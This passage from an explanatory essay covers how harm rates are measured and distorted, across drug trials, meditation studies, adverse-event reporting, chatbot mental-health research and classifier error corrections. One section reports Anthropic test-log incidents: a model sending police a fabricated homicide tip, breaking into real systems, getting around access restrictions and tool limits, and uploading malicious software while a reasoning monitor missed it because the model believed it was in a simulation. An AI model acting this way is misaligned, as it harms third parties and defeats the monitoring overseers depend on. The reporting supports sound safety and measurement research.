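The longer window therefore increased the number of cases by more than two-thirds but slightly lowered the ratio. Among people who started treatment, the excess risk rose from about 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points, though the second figure is rough because of the missing follow-up data. The trial's final report, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), used a different main outcome that combined non-fatal heart attacks and strokes with deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic and unknown causes. There were 59 cases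 in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79. Risk also appeared to be higher in the first year after people stopped taking rofecoxib, but this could have been due to chance.

A window can also be too long. If a drug does no harm after the first month off treatment, later events are background cases, which pull the ratio towards 1. Similarly, the rate ratio for muscle symptoms in the statin trials was 1.07 in the first year but 1.03 overall.

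Bresalier's team originally reported that the extra risk from rofecoxib became apparent only after 18 months. If so, an 18-month trial would have missed it, and shorter courses of treatment might have been safe. The journal published a correction in 2006. Physician's First Watch (2006) quoted the journal's statistical consultant as saying that "one could not conclude from the data" that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by the 18-month figure. Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic argued in a letter that the two groups had begun to diverge within four to six months, according to HealthDay.

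The 2008 report supported the critics because the hazard ratio for its main outcome did not change substantially over time. Even in the original results, rates of heart failure and related problems had diverged between the groups after about five months, and these problems were more than four times as common on rofecoxib.

### Lifetime reports and short trials of meditation

Surveys can cover a much longer period than trials by asking about people's whole lives. For *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (2021), Goldberg, Lam and colleagues questioned 434 US adults who had tried meditation at least once. The participants had first tried it an average of 14 years earlier.

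| Attributed to meditation, at any time in their lives | Share of the 434 |
|---|---|
| At least one effect from a list | 50.0% |
| A "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experience | 32.3% |
| Any impairment of their ability to function | 10.6% |
| Impairment lasting more than a day | 6.0% |
| Impairment lasting a month or more | 1.2% |

The 1.2% is five people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.7%. The rate also depends on whether a symptom or impairment has to last for a month. About 10% of the sample had a symptom, such as anxiety or poor sleep, for that long, roughly nine times as many as had impairment for a month. In Pauly's survey, 22% reported ever having a particularly unpleasant experience that they thought meditation might have caused. About 1% described one that had lasting or life-threatening consequences or put them in hospital.

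The first meditation-app trial by Beloborodova and colleagues used Goldberg's questions and got rates similar to Goldberg's in only two weeks. In the trial, 27.9% of participants had a challenging, difficult or distressing experience, 65.4% reported at least one effect from the list, and 6.7% had some impairment. Lifetime rates should be much higher than rates from a short trial, because people have far more time to have a bad experience. A review that Goldberg and colleagues cite does seem to show such a difference, with adverse effects in 3.7% of people in experiments and 33.2% in observational studies.

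The trial recruited students who were already anxious or depressed, which probably raised its rates. The students also had to recall only two weeks, while Goldberg's respondents may have forgotten some of what happened years before. Goldberg's list of effects had no option for anything that lasted less than a few days.

Another of Goldberg's results raises doubts about memory. People who had first meditated long ago were no more likely to report distress than recent beginners. If bad experiences happened at a steady rate and people remembered them, those who started earlier should have reported more. Most bad experiences may come early, or people may forget the old ones. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, a plan for a study that will follow meditators over time, cites memory errors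 and the lack of information about timing as reasons for this design.

Short trials cannot detect harm that lasts longer than they do. Three students in the two-week trial reported impairment lasting more than a week, but the trial would have found no month-long impairment from meditating during it, however harmful the app was. Britton's team could find such cases (6% of participants) because it interviewed people 20 weeks after the start of a trial with an eight-week course.

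Even a few extra minutes can change the measured rate of distress. Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, randomly assigned 5,049 adults to meditate or use the internet as usual for a single session of 5 or 10 minutes. Distress was about equally common in the meditation and internet groups, at 4.1% overall. It was more common in 10-minute sessions than in 5-minute ones (about 4.8% against 3.5%, by my rough conversion of the published odds ratio).

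The effect of session length did not differ detectably between meditation and internet use, so part of the increase may reflect the extra time for something distressing to happen. The researchers asked about distress only once, right after the session, so they would have missed any distress that developed that evening.

### What a single chatbot conversation leaves out

Most published rates for AI systems come from an even narrower window, a single conversation. Sharma and McCain's study of Claude, for example, could not link a conversation to what the same user wrote a week later. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a single conversation is the wrong unit for measuring mental health risk, which often builds gradually. They cite a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000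 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

According to Morrin's team, many safety tests score a single reply, and newer ones tend to use five turns, while harmful spirals in real life often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A longer conversation is more likely to include a harmful reply even if the chatbot behaves no worse as it goes on. If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a user has a 0.1% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in 10 replies and a 26% chance in 3,000.

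Chatbots may also behave worse in long conversations. In a 40-turn test OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as conversations went on. The October version was more stable. Researchers can separate this decline from the effect of length alone by calculating the chance of a harmful reply at each turn, among conversations that have not yet had one. If that chance stays level, longer conversations are riskier only because they contain more replies. Morrin's team similarly recommends measuring how many turns typically pass before the first sign of high risk.

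Some harm leaves little trace in the text of a conversation, however long the text is. A user might sleep less, see friends less often or use the chatbot compulsively without either side writing anything alarming. Two people can also write similar messages in very different states of mind, and psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then find out how those people slept and what they did next.

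Observing users after a conversation is especially important when the chatbot has refused to continue. A test may record the refusal as a success without tracking whether the user then finds help or feels abandoned when they most need support. Morrin's team cites research on psychotherapy and crisis lines, where abrupt endings can interrupt recovery, but accepts that this research does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

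Morrin and colleagues argue for better measurement but give no rate of harm. The real-life cases they describe came to public attention because they ended badly, so they can't show how often long conversations end badly. The surveys they cite link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but don't show whether the heavy use was a cause or a symptom. Morrin and colleagues also accept that checks on single replies remain essential for immediate dangers.

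A study that followed users over time could address some of these problems. It would have to start before people began using the chatbot heavily, to show whether their distress came first, and keep following people who stopped using it. A company that relies on its own logs cannot observe users after they leave, which is a stricter limit than APPROVe's 14 days. Morrin's team proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to later hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. Such a register would still need a comparison group and a count of all users to produce a rate, and people who are very unwell may be the least likely to agree to take part.

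## How cases are found

In *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2006), Stephen Bent and two colleagues measured how much the form of a question changes a harm rate. They studied 214 men with enlarged prostates who were all taking a placebo during the run-in period before a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy. They randomly assigned each man to answer an open question about medical problems, a more specific open question, or a long checklist of common side effects.

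| Form of question | Men who reported at least one problem | Total problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 14% | 11 |
| More specific open question | 13% | 14 |
| Checklist | 77% | 238 |

The checklist found more than five times as many men with a problem as the open question did, and about 22 times as many problems. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and because the men were randomly assigned, those who got the checklist were probably no less healthy than the others.

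None of these problems could be an effect of saw palmetto, because nobody had taken any. The 77% is therefore a rate of adverse events, not adverse effects, and it shows how many complaints people on an inactive pill can report when given a thorough list. A study with no comparison group that gave a checklist to people using a new product could report a similar rate even if the product were harmless.

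### What open questions miss

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though usually a smaller gap. The Cochrane systematic review *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health in order to collect information* covered 33 studies, most of which compared open questions with checklists or rating scales. Where the reviewers could calculate the ratio, the share of people reporting at least one adverse event was 0.12 to 0.64 times as high with an open question as with a checklist. In Bent's trial the ratio was about 0.18.

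An open question might still be the better method if it missed only trivial complaints, but the evidence in the review is mixed. Six studies give this idea some support. People tended to mention the more severe or bothersome problems when asked an open question, and some milder ones came up only when researchers asked about them specifically. But in two other studies, people mentioned quite severe or debilitating problems only in an interview, and some studies found no difference in the kind of problem each method picked up.

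People answering an open question may leave out serious problems. Someone who has lost interest in sex may be embarrassed to say so, and someone who has slept badly for a month may not think of it as a medical problem. An open question therefore isn't equivalent to a checklist with a higher severity threshold. Researchers who want only severe cases can ask about each problem and then ask how bad it was, as Britton's team did with meditators.

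Cochrane concluded that the two methods may be complementary. If researchers use both, the order matters, because a person who has just read a list of symptoms can no longer give an unprompted answer. The reviewers could not tell whether the form of the question affects how well a trial detects a difference between a drug and a placebo. A checklist should pick up more of a drug's real effects, but it also picks up more unrelated complaints, such as headaches and poor sleep, in both groups, which can make a small effect harder to detect.

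### Waiting for someone to report

Regulators find many side effects of drugs through spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected reactions unprompted, for example through the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Spontaneous reporting covers everyone who takes a drug, including people whom trials usually exclude, and it can pick up reactions too rare for any trial to detect.

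A case has to get through several steps to reach the regulator. Suppose 1,000 people have a reaction. Half of them mention it to a doctor, the doctors suspect the drug in 40% of those cases, and they report 30% of their suspicions. The regulator receives:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 reports

No single step in this example loses more than 70% of the cases that reach it, but together they lose 94%.

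That is also the typical figure in practice. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared spontaneous reports with a more thorough way of finding cases. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For serious reactions, the median was lower in general practice, at 80%, but still 95% in hospitals.

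Under-reporting varies too much between studies to be corrected by multiplying the number of reports by 17, even though about one reaction in 17 is reported at the median. Sixty reports would mean about 330 reactions if 82% went unreported and 3,000 if 98% did, and a quarter of the studies found that more than 98% went unreported.

The share of cases that people report can also change over time. If 1,000 people a year have a reaction to a drug and the reported share rises from 6% to 12% after a television documentary, the number of reports doubles even though the drug is no more dangerous. News coverage of chatbots and psychosis could have the same effect on complaints to AI companies and on what patients tell their doctors.

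### Three searches of the same hospital wards

Comparisons between studies can't separate the effect of the search method from differences between patients. Jha, Kuperman and colleagues avoided this problem in *Identifying Adverse Drug Events* (1998) by using three methods on the same patients, on nine wards of an American hospital over eight months. In the first, nurses and pharmacists voluntarily reported injuries from drugs, with regular encouragement from the researchers. In the second, reviewers separately read patients' charts. The third used a trigger tool, a computer program that searched for clues such as an order for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. A reviewer then checked the record of each patient it flagged.

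| Method | Drug injuries found | Share of the 617 found by any method | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 23 | 4% | 5 hours |
| Trigger tool | 275 | 45% | 11 hours |
| Chart review | 398 | 65% | 55 hours |

Chart review, the most laborious method, missed more than a third of the known injuries. Only 76 injuries turned up in both the chart review and the computer search. Chart review was probably better at finding symptoms described in notes, while the computer search was better at finding abnormal laboratory results and antidotes.

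This small overlap suggests that all three methods missed many more. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and then see what share of a second catch has marks. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that two methods find and *m* is the number that both find, the estimated total is:

*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ÷ *m* = (275 × 398) ÷ 76 ≈ 1,440

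The 617 known injuries were fewer than half of the estimated 1,440. The calculation assumes that an injury found by one method is as likely as any other to be found by the second. The estimate is too high if the program and the reviewers were good at finding different kinds of injury, as seems likely here, and too low if both mostly found the obvious ones.

Patients know about some problems that never get into their charts. In *Comparing patient-reported hospital adverse events with medical record review*, Weissman, Schneider and Weingart (2008) compared interviews with former patients to their hospital records. Nearly 23% of patients reported a complication, while the records showed one for about 11%, according to *Surveying Patients Can Help Reduce Occurrences Of Adverse Events In Hospitals*. Part of the gap may exist because patients could also report complications from just after their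 stay, when the hospital was no longer observing them.

### Chatbots in Danish psychiatric records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) studied chatbot use among psychiatric patients in Denmark using only medical records. They started with everyone who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025, which gave them 53,974 patients and 10.7 million clinical notes.

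They then searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings generated with ChatGPT, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read these notes for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's mental health problems. They settled disagreements by discussion and identified 38 patients.

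| Group | Patients | Share of all patients | Share of patients with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one contact with the services | 53,974 | 100% | |
| Notes contain a search term | 126 | 0.23% | 100% |
| Notes compatible with potentially harmful consequences | 38 | 0.07% | 30% |
| Notes describe seemingly constructive use for mental health | 32 | 0.06% | 25% |
| Notes describe help with practical tasks | 20 | 0.04% | 16% |

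Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The other categories each had fewer than five patients, and Danish privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers for these categories or describing individual cases.

The broad case definition included patients who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, whether or not they acted on the answer, and patients whose delusions were about a chatbot. Some of the 38 may therefore be examples of harm potential. The researchers warned that the notes are in no way evidence of causation, but the OECD monitor's description of the study did not reflect this.

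They also warned against reading the results as an incidence rate, because clinicians had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. The search terms were also narrow and would have missed a note saying that a patient "talks to an AI all night" or one that mentioned only Replika or Character.AI.

The 0.07% is thus likely to leave out many cases that fit the definition. If clinicians' notes captured one such case in ten, the true number would be 380 patients, or 0.7%. If they captured one in 50, it would be 1,900, or 3.5%. Nobody knows the share. The denominator is also too large, because it includes patients who never used a chatbot and some whose last contact was before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. (OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is the same number by coincidence.)

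The 30% has a different problem. Clinicians are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems relevant to a patient's illness. Suppose 10,000 patients use chatbots and 1% of them, 100 people, are harmed. Clinicians mention the chatbot in the notes of 30% of the harmed patients and 0.7% of the others. That gives 30 harmed patients and about 69 unharmed ones whose notes mention a chatbot, so about 30% of the patients with a mention were harmed, although the true rate among all chatbot users is 1%.

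The same selection affects the comparison between 38 patients with potentially harmful use and 32 with seemingly constructive use. A psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a patient's paranoia than that one helped a patient feel less lonely.

Aarhus University said in its press release that the number of entries on potentially harmful chatbot use had clearly increased over time. The paper describes an increase in notes containing the search terms, whether or not those notes described harm. Many more people started using chatbots during these years, and clinicians heard more about them, so the number of notes would probably have risen even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

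The study's main contribution is showing that clinicians in an ordinary psychiatric service were recording cases like those in the news, when most of the evidence came from newspapers and online forums. To estimate a rate, a clinic could spend a few months asking every new patient the same questions about chatbot use. If 10 of 1,000 patients described harm, the rate would be 1%, with a plausible range from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even a survey this small would give a more useful estimate than a search of ten million notes, though it would still depend on patients' memories and their judgement of the cause.

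### Surveys and chat logs

Researchers who study the general public can ask people about their chatbot use or examine what they wrote. The two methods give very different impressions of how common AI companionship is. Companionship is a type of use, not a harm, but many arguments about chatbot harm start with an estimate of how many people use chatbots for companionship.

In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about technology, published a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters" and distinguished them from assistants that mainly answer questions. A teenager who had once spent ten minutes joking with a fictional character could be counted in the 72%.

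In the same survey, 33% of all respondents had used a companion for social interaction or relationships, which included friendship, emotional support, romance and practising conversation. Counting only teenagers who had used a companion for a social purpose, rather than all who had used one, more than halves the rate.

A Gallup survey that 404 Media reported in November 2026 also found that 33% of young people had used AI as a companion. Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, so the match with the American figure may be a coincidence. The 33% and the 72% do not show that companionship became less common between 2025 and 2026. Asking about advice instead of companionship gave a much higher figure, 68%. Another Common Sense Media survey, which OPB reported in October 2026, found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used "an AI chatbot or companion",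 wording that also covers a child who asked ChatGPT for help with fractions.

Logs give far lower figures than surveys. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. Claude is not designed as a companion and its users must be at least 18, so both the product and the people differ from those in the Common Sense Media survey. Another difference is that surveys count people, while logs count conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have 200 chatbot conversations a year, and 330 of these people have two conversations for companionship. A survey could accurately report that 33% of people had used AI as a companion, while the logs would accurately show that 0.33% of conversations (660 of 200,000) were for companionship.

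Each method also misses cases that the other can find. A company's logs cover only its own product, and someone may use ChatGPT for work and a different app for company. Logs show what people wrote but not how they felt about it afterwards. In the 2025 survey, 34% of teenagers who used AI companions said that something a companion had said or done had made them uncomfortable. Many of them may have simply closed the app, leaving nothing in the conversation for a classifier to find. (This is a rate of discomfort, and an uncomfortable moment can be anything from an odd joke to a sexual advance.)

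But people forget conversations, leave out embarrassing ones and interpret the same question differently. A survey also can't establish what the chatbot wrote. Researchers could learn more by asking volunteers about their experiences and, with permission, checking the answers against their chat histories. The overlap between the two sources would then give a rough idea of how many cases both had missed, as it did for the hospital wards.

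### Incidents in Anthropic's test logs

Sometimes only the developer can find a case. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide during an automated test in which it made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

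Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the event. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, only after the company told them about it on October 7. A count based on complaints from the police would have been zero, and so would a count of known cases that Anthropic made in August.

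The tip is one of the cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026. The company sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

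Anthropic presented these cases as examples, so they don't show how often Claude submits forms it shouldn't. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many test runs gave Claude access to live websites with such forms, and how thoroughly Anthropic searched the logs of those runs. Outsiders can't easily look for more cases, because Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

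Anthropic had published more about its search methods a month earlier, in a September report on more serious incidents. In those incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It found a fourth incident, from January, in that set.

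Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| Search | Incidents | Transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
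| Wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The wider search found more incidents but gives a rate about 2,600 times lower, because most of the added transcripts came from situations in which Claude had little or no opportunity to attack a real system. The first rate is closer to the risk in a cybersecurity test with an accidental internet connection, though its denominator leaves out the missing transcripts. Neither rate applies to ordinary Claude users. One of the first three incidents consisted of four separate test runs against the same target, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the first rate to about 1 in 23,500.

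Anthropic's conclusion from a search of 481 million transcripts covers only incidents at least as severe as the four it already knew about. The company published that conclusion on September 9 and found the police tip 19 days later. The conclusion still holds, because Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe. But Claude had done other untoward things on the internet, which the September result did not rule out.

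Detection methods can also miss the cases that matter most. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which look for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would have caught the main incidents. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

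## Classifier errors when harm is rare

Most published rates for AI systems come from a classifier, usually a language model with written instructions, that labels transcripts. Anthropic's monitor missed a serious incident, but when harm is rare, false alarms can distort a rate far more than missed cases do.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is a true case, and a classifier has 99% sensitivity (it flags 99% of the cases) and 99% specificity (it leaves 99% of the non-cases unflagged). In a million conversations, it would produce these flags:

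| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 99 |
| Non-cases | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 1%. The measured rate is 1.01%, roughly 100 times the true rate. Catching the one missed case would make almost no difference to either figure. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.99%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

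Social media companies have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of acceptable content makes about half of all detections false, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. Its reviewers usually find that the false positives are borderline material, so even an inflated rate gives some information about what users see.

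Stamatis and colleagues measured these errors in real conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash. Clinicians who could not see the classifier's labels read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The classifier had flagged all six and five others, a specificity of 99.2%. Its measured rate was therefore 1.8% instead of 1.0%, and just over half its flags were correct. On a general-purpose chatbot where only 1 in 10,000 conversations was a case, the same specificity would make about one flag in 85 correct. (Six cases are also too few to establish the sensitivity, which could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.)

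### Precision and recall

OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). The company accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI's post doesn't report its system's precision or recall, so readers can't tell how many of the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania are false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,400, those errors alone would produce the whole 0.07%. Similarly, one wrong flag in 10,000 messages would produce the whole per-message rate of 0.01%. The real error rates may be much lower, and OpenAI may have corrected for them.

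The trade-off depends on where researchers set the threshold. Stamatis's team ran its classifier four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. It flagged 576 of them at least once and 258 at least three times. Requiring three flags instead of one cuts the measured rate from 5.8% to 2.6%. The looser rule makes sense when clinicians will check the results, because dismissing a false alarm takes them only a few minutes, but it makes less sense for a rate that nobody checks.

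A classifier can also miss so many cases that a low measured rate doesn't show that harm is rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested language models as judges of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one test it reported none. If a judge makes no false positives and catches one case in five, researchers can estimate the true rate by multiplying the measured rate by five, but if the measured rate is zero, the estimate is also zero.

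### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Researchers who know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Let *T* be the true rate, *M* the measured rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Flags come either from true cases that the classifier catches or from non-cases that it wrongly flags:

*M* = *Se* × *T* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *T*)

Collecting the terms that contain *T* gives:

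*M* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *T* + (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *T* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*T* = (*M* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if there were no true cases. The denominator adjusts for the cases the classifier misses and for the fact that true cases cannot be false alarms. With the figures from the first example, the formula gives the true rate: (0.010098 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.98 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

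For rare events, however, a tiny error in the assumed specificity makes the corrected rate badly wrong. If researchers took the specificity in that example to be 99.1% instead of 99%, they would get a corrected rate of 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. If they took it to be 98.9%, they would get a negative rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is poor. For a classifier no better than guessing, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined.

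The correction works much better for common events. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity (*Se*) and 94.2% specificity (*Sp*), and found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of the add-on packages for AI agents it examined. The corrected rate is 26.5%. The two rates are close because false alarms and missed cases cancel out exactly when the true rate is (1 − *Sp*) ÷ [(1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*)], which is about 25% for this classifier.

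### A rate of mental health conversations below zero

The classifier in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* had similar accuracy, with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Correcting McBain's broad rate, 4.90% of the WildChat conversations, gives:

(0.049 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = −0.001 ÷ 0.82 ≈ −0.12%

A true rate can't be negative. The formula gives a negative rate here because a classifier with 95% specificity should flag 5% of conversations even if none of them concern mental health, and this one flagged slightly fewer. Rounding alone could explain the negative result, since a specificity of 95.4% rounds to 95% and would give a corrected rate of about 0.4%.

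The result also does not mean that the true rate is zero or close to it. Human reviewers found mental health conversations in the sample they used to check the classifier. That sample differs from the full collection in ways that make the specificity measured on it a poor guide to the classifier's specificity on the full collection.

For the check, two reviewers labeled each of 370 conversations "yes" or "no" for whether it was related to mental health, and a third settled disagreements. McBain's team describes the conversations as randomly selected. That label matches neither definition behind the published rates, although it is closer to the broad one. The main article doesn't specify which classifier scores counted as a "yes" in this comparison.

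The published accuracy figures imply that the reviewers accepted about 39 of the 370 conversations as mental health related, and that the classifier found about 34 of these and wrongly flagged about 17 others. It therefore flagged roughly 51 conversations, or 14% of the sample, compared with 4.90% of the full collection. A random sample of 370 should have had about 18 flags, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Either the sample had a higher share of mental health conversations than the collection, or the classifier used a looser cut-off during the check.

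In both cases, the specificity in the full collection could be well above 95%. A classifier can easily rule out harm in a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, but it may wrongly flag a short story about a grieving widow. Its specificity is therefore lower in a sample with many borderline conversations than in ordinary traffic. The table shows the effect of changing the specificity if the sensitivity stays at 87%.

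| Specificity in the full collection | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | −0.1% |
| 96% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 2.3% |
| 98% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 5.5% |

The published confidence interval for the broad rate runs from 4.84% to 4.95%, but it accounts only for sampling error. Changing the classifier's specificity by one percentage point changes the corrected rate by about ten times the width of that interval.

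If the 370 conversations were a simple random sample, no correction would be needed. The reviewers' labels would give a rate of about 39 in 370, or 10.5%, more than twice the classifier's. The same check can therefore give a rate below zero or above 10%, depending on what one assumes about the sample.

The check is even less informative about McBain's narrow rate of 0.21%. The classifier's specificity under the narrow definition must have been at least about 99.8%, because otherwise false alarms alone would have exceeded 0.21%. But a classifier that accurate could still be wrong about most of the 1,317 conversations it counted. There are few enough of these that people could read them all to check.

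### Anthropic's severity ratings

Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, with one person who rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. They report that the classifier gave exactly the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one severity level in 96%.

"Within one level" is a lenient test for a study whose best-known figure is a rate of severe cases. The scale has only four levels, and a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe would pass. Errors between moderate and severe tend to inflate the severe rate because there are many more moderate cases to mislabel. The study found about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, of which about 1,140 were severe (0.076% of 1.5 million) and about 6,060 were moderate.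 If these counts were correct, a classifier that labelled 5% of the moderate cases as severe would add 303 cases and raise the severe rate by 27%, to about 0.096%. Labelling 5% of the severe cases as moderate would remove only 57.

The smaller model screened the 1.5 million conversations and passed on only 110,233 for full ratings. This probably prevented many false positives, as the researchers suggest, though they didn't measure the effect. Even so, wrongly rating 1% of those 110,233 as severe would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the study's entire count. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out a 1% error rate, because even if the classifier had made no such errors in them, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

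The screen also misses real cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it dropped 12% of those that the full classifier rated as moderate or severe on at least one scale, and 11.7% for the distortion scales alone. Correcting for that loss would raise the severe rate from 0.076% to about 0.086%, or less if the screen keeps severe cases more reliably than moderate ones, as it appears to. The test compared the screen with another model's ratings, not a human's.

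Both checks used English-language conversations or other material from users who had clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the human-rated set deliberately included extra severe cases. The screen passed about 22% of the feedback conversations but only 7% of ordinary ones, so the two groups clearly differ. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its classifier agreed with a single human on 92.4% of 2,959 labels, but the researchers had selected the replies to include enough rare cases, and they warn that the figure does not measure accuracy in the whole population.

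Anthropic's evidence is weakest for signs that beliefs had become distorted. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the classifier agreed with them on a handful of known examples. They argued that a classifier prone to false positives would have made many obvious mistakes when it searched the larger feedback dataset. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because they published no false positive rate. The classifier found signs of distorted beliefs in only about one in ten of the conversations it checked for them, so a false positive rate of 10% could account for nearly all of these findings.

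### When clinicians disagree

The checks on Claude and ChatGPT conversations treat human labels as the truth. OpenAI found that mental health clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable. This affects how far to trust scores for ChatGPT's replies, but it does not measure how well OpenAI detects distress in users.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies but chose them independently, they would agree 68% of the time. Two clinicians who agree on 74% of replies can also differ by up to 26 percentage points in the share they reject. One might reject 10% and the other 36%, and the model's failure rate would then depend heavily on which of them set the standard.

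High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about rare cases. McBain's two reviewers disagreed on only 22 of 370 conversations, but that is more than half the number they eventually accepted as mental health related.

A doctor can check a cancer scan against a biopsy, but there is no equivalent test for a reply to someone in distress. A classifier's "specificity" therefore only describes how well it matches particular raters' judgement. Adding raters helps if they disagree because they sometimes misread or get tired, but if they have different ideas of good care, it only changes the mix of ideas in the average.

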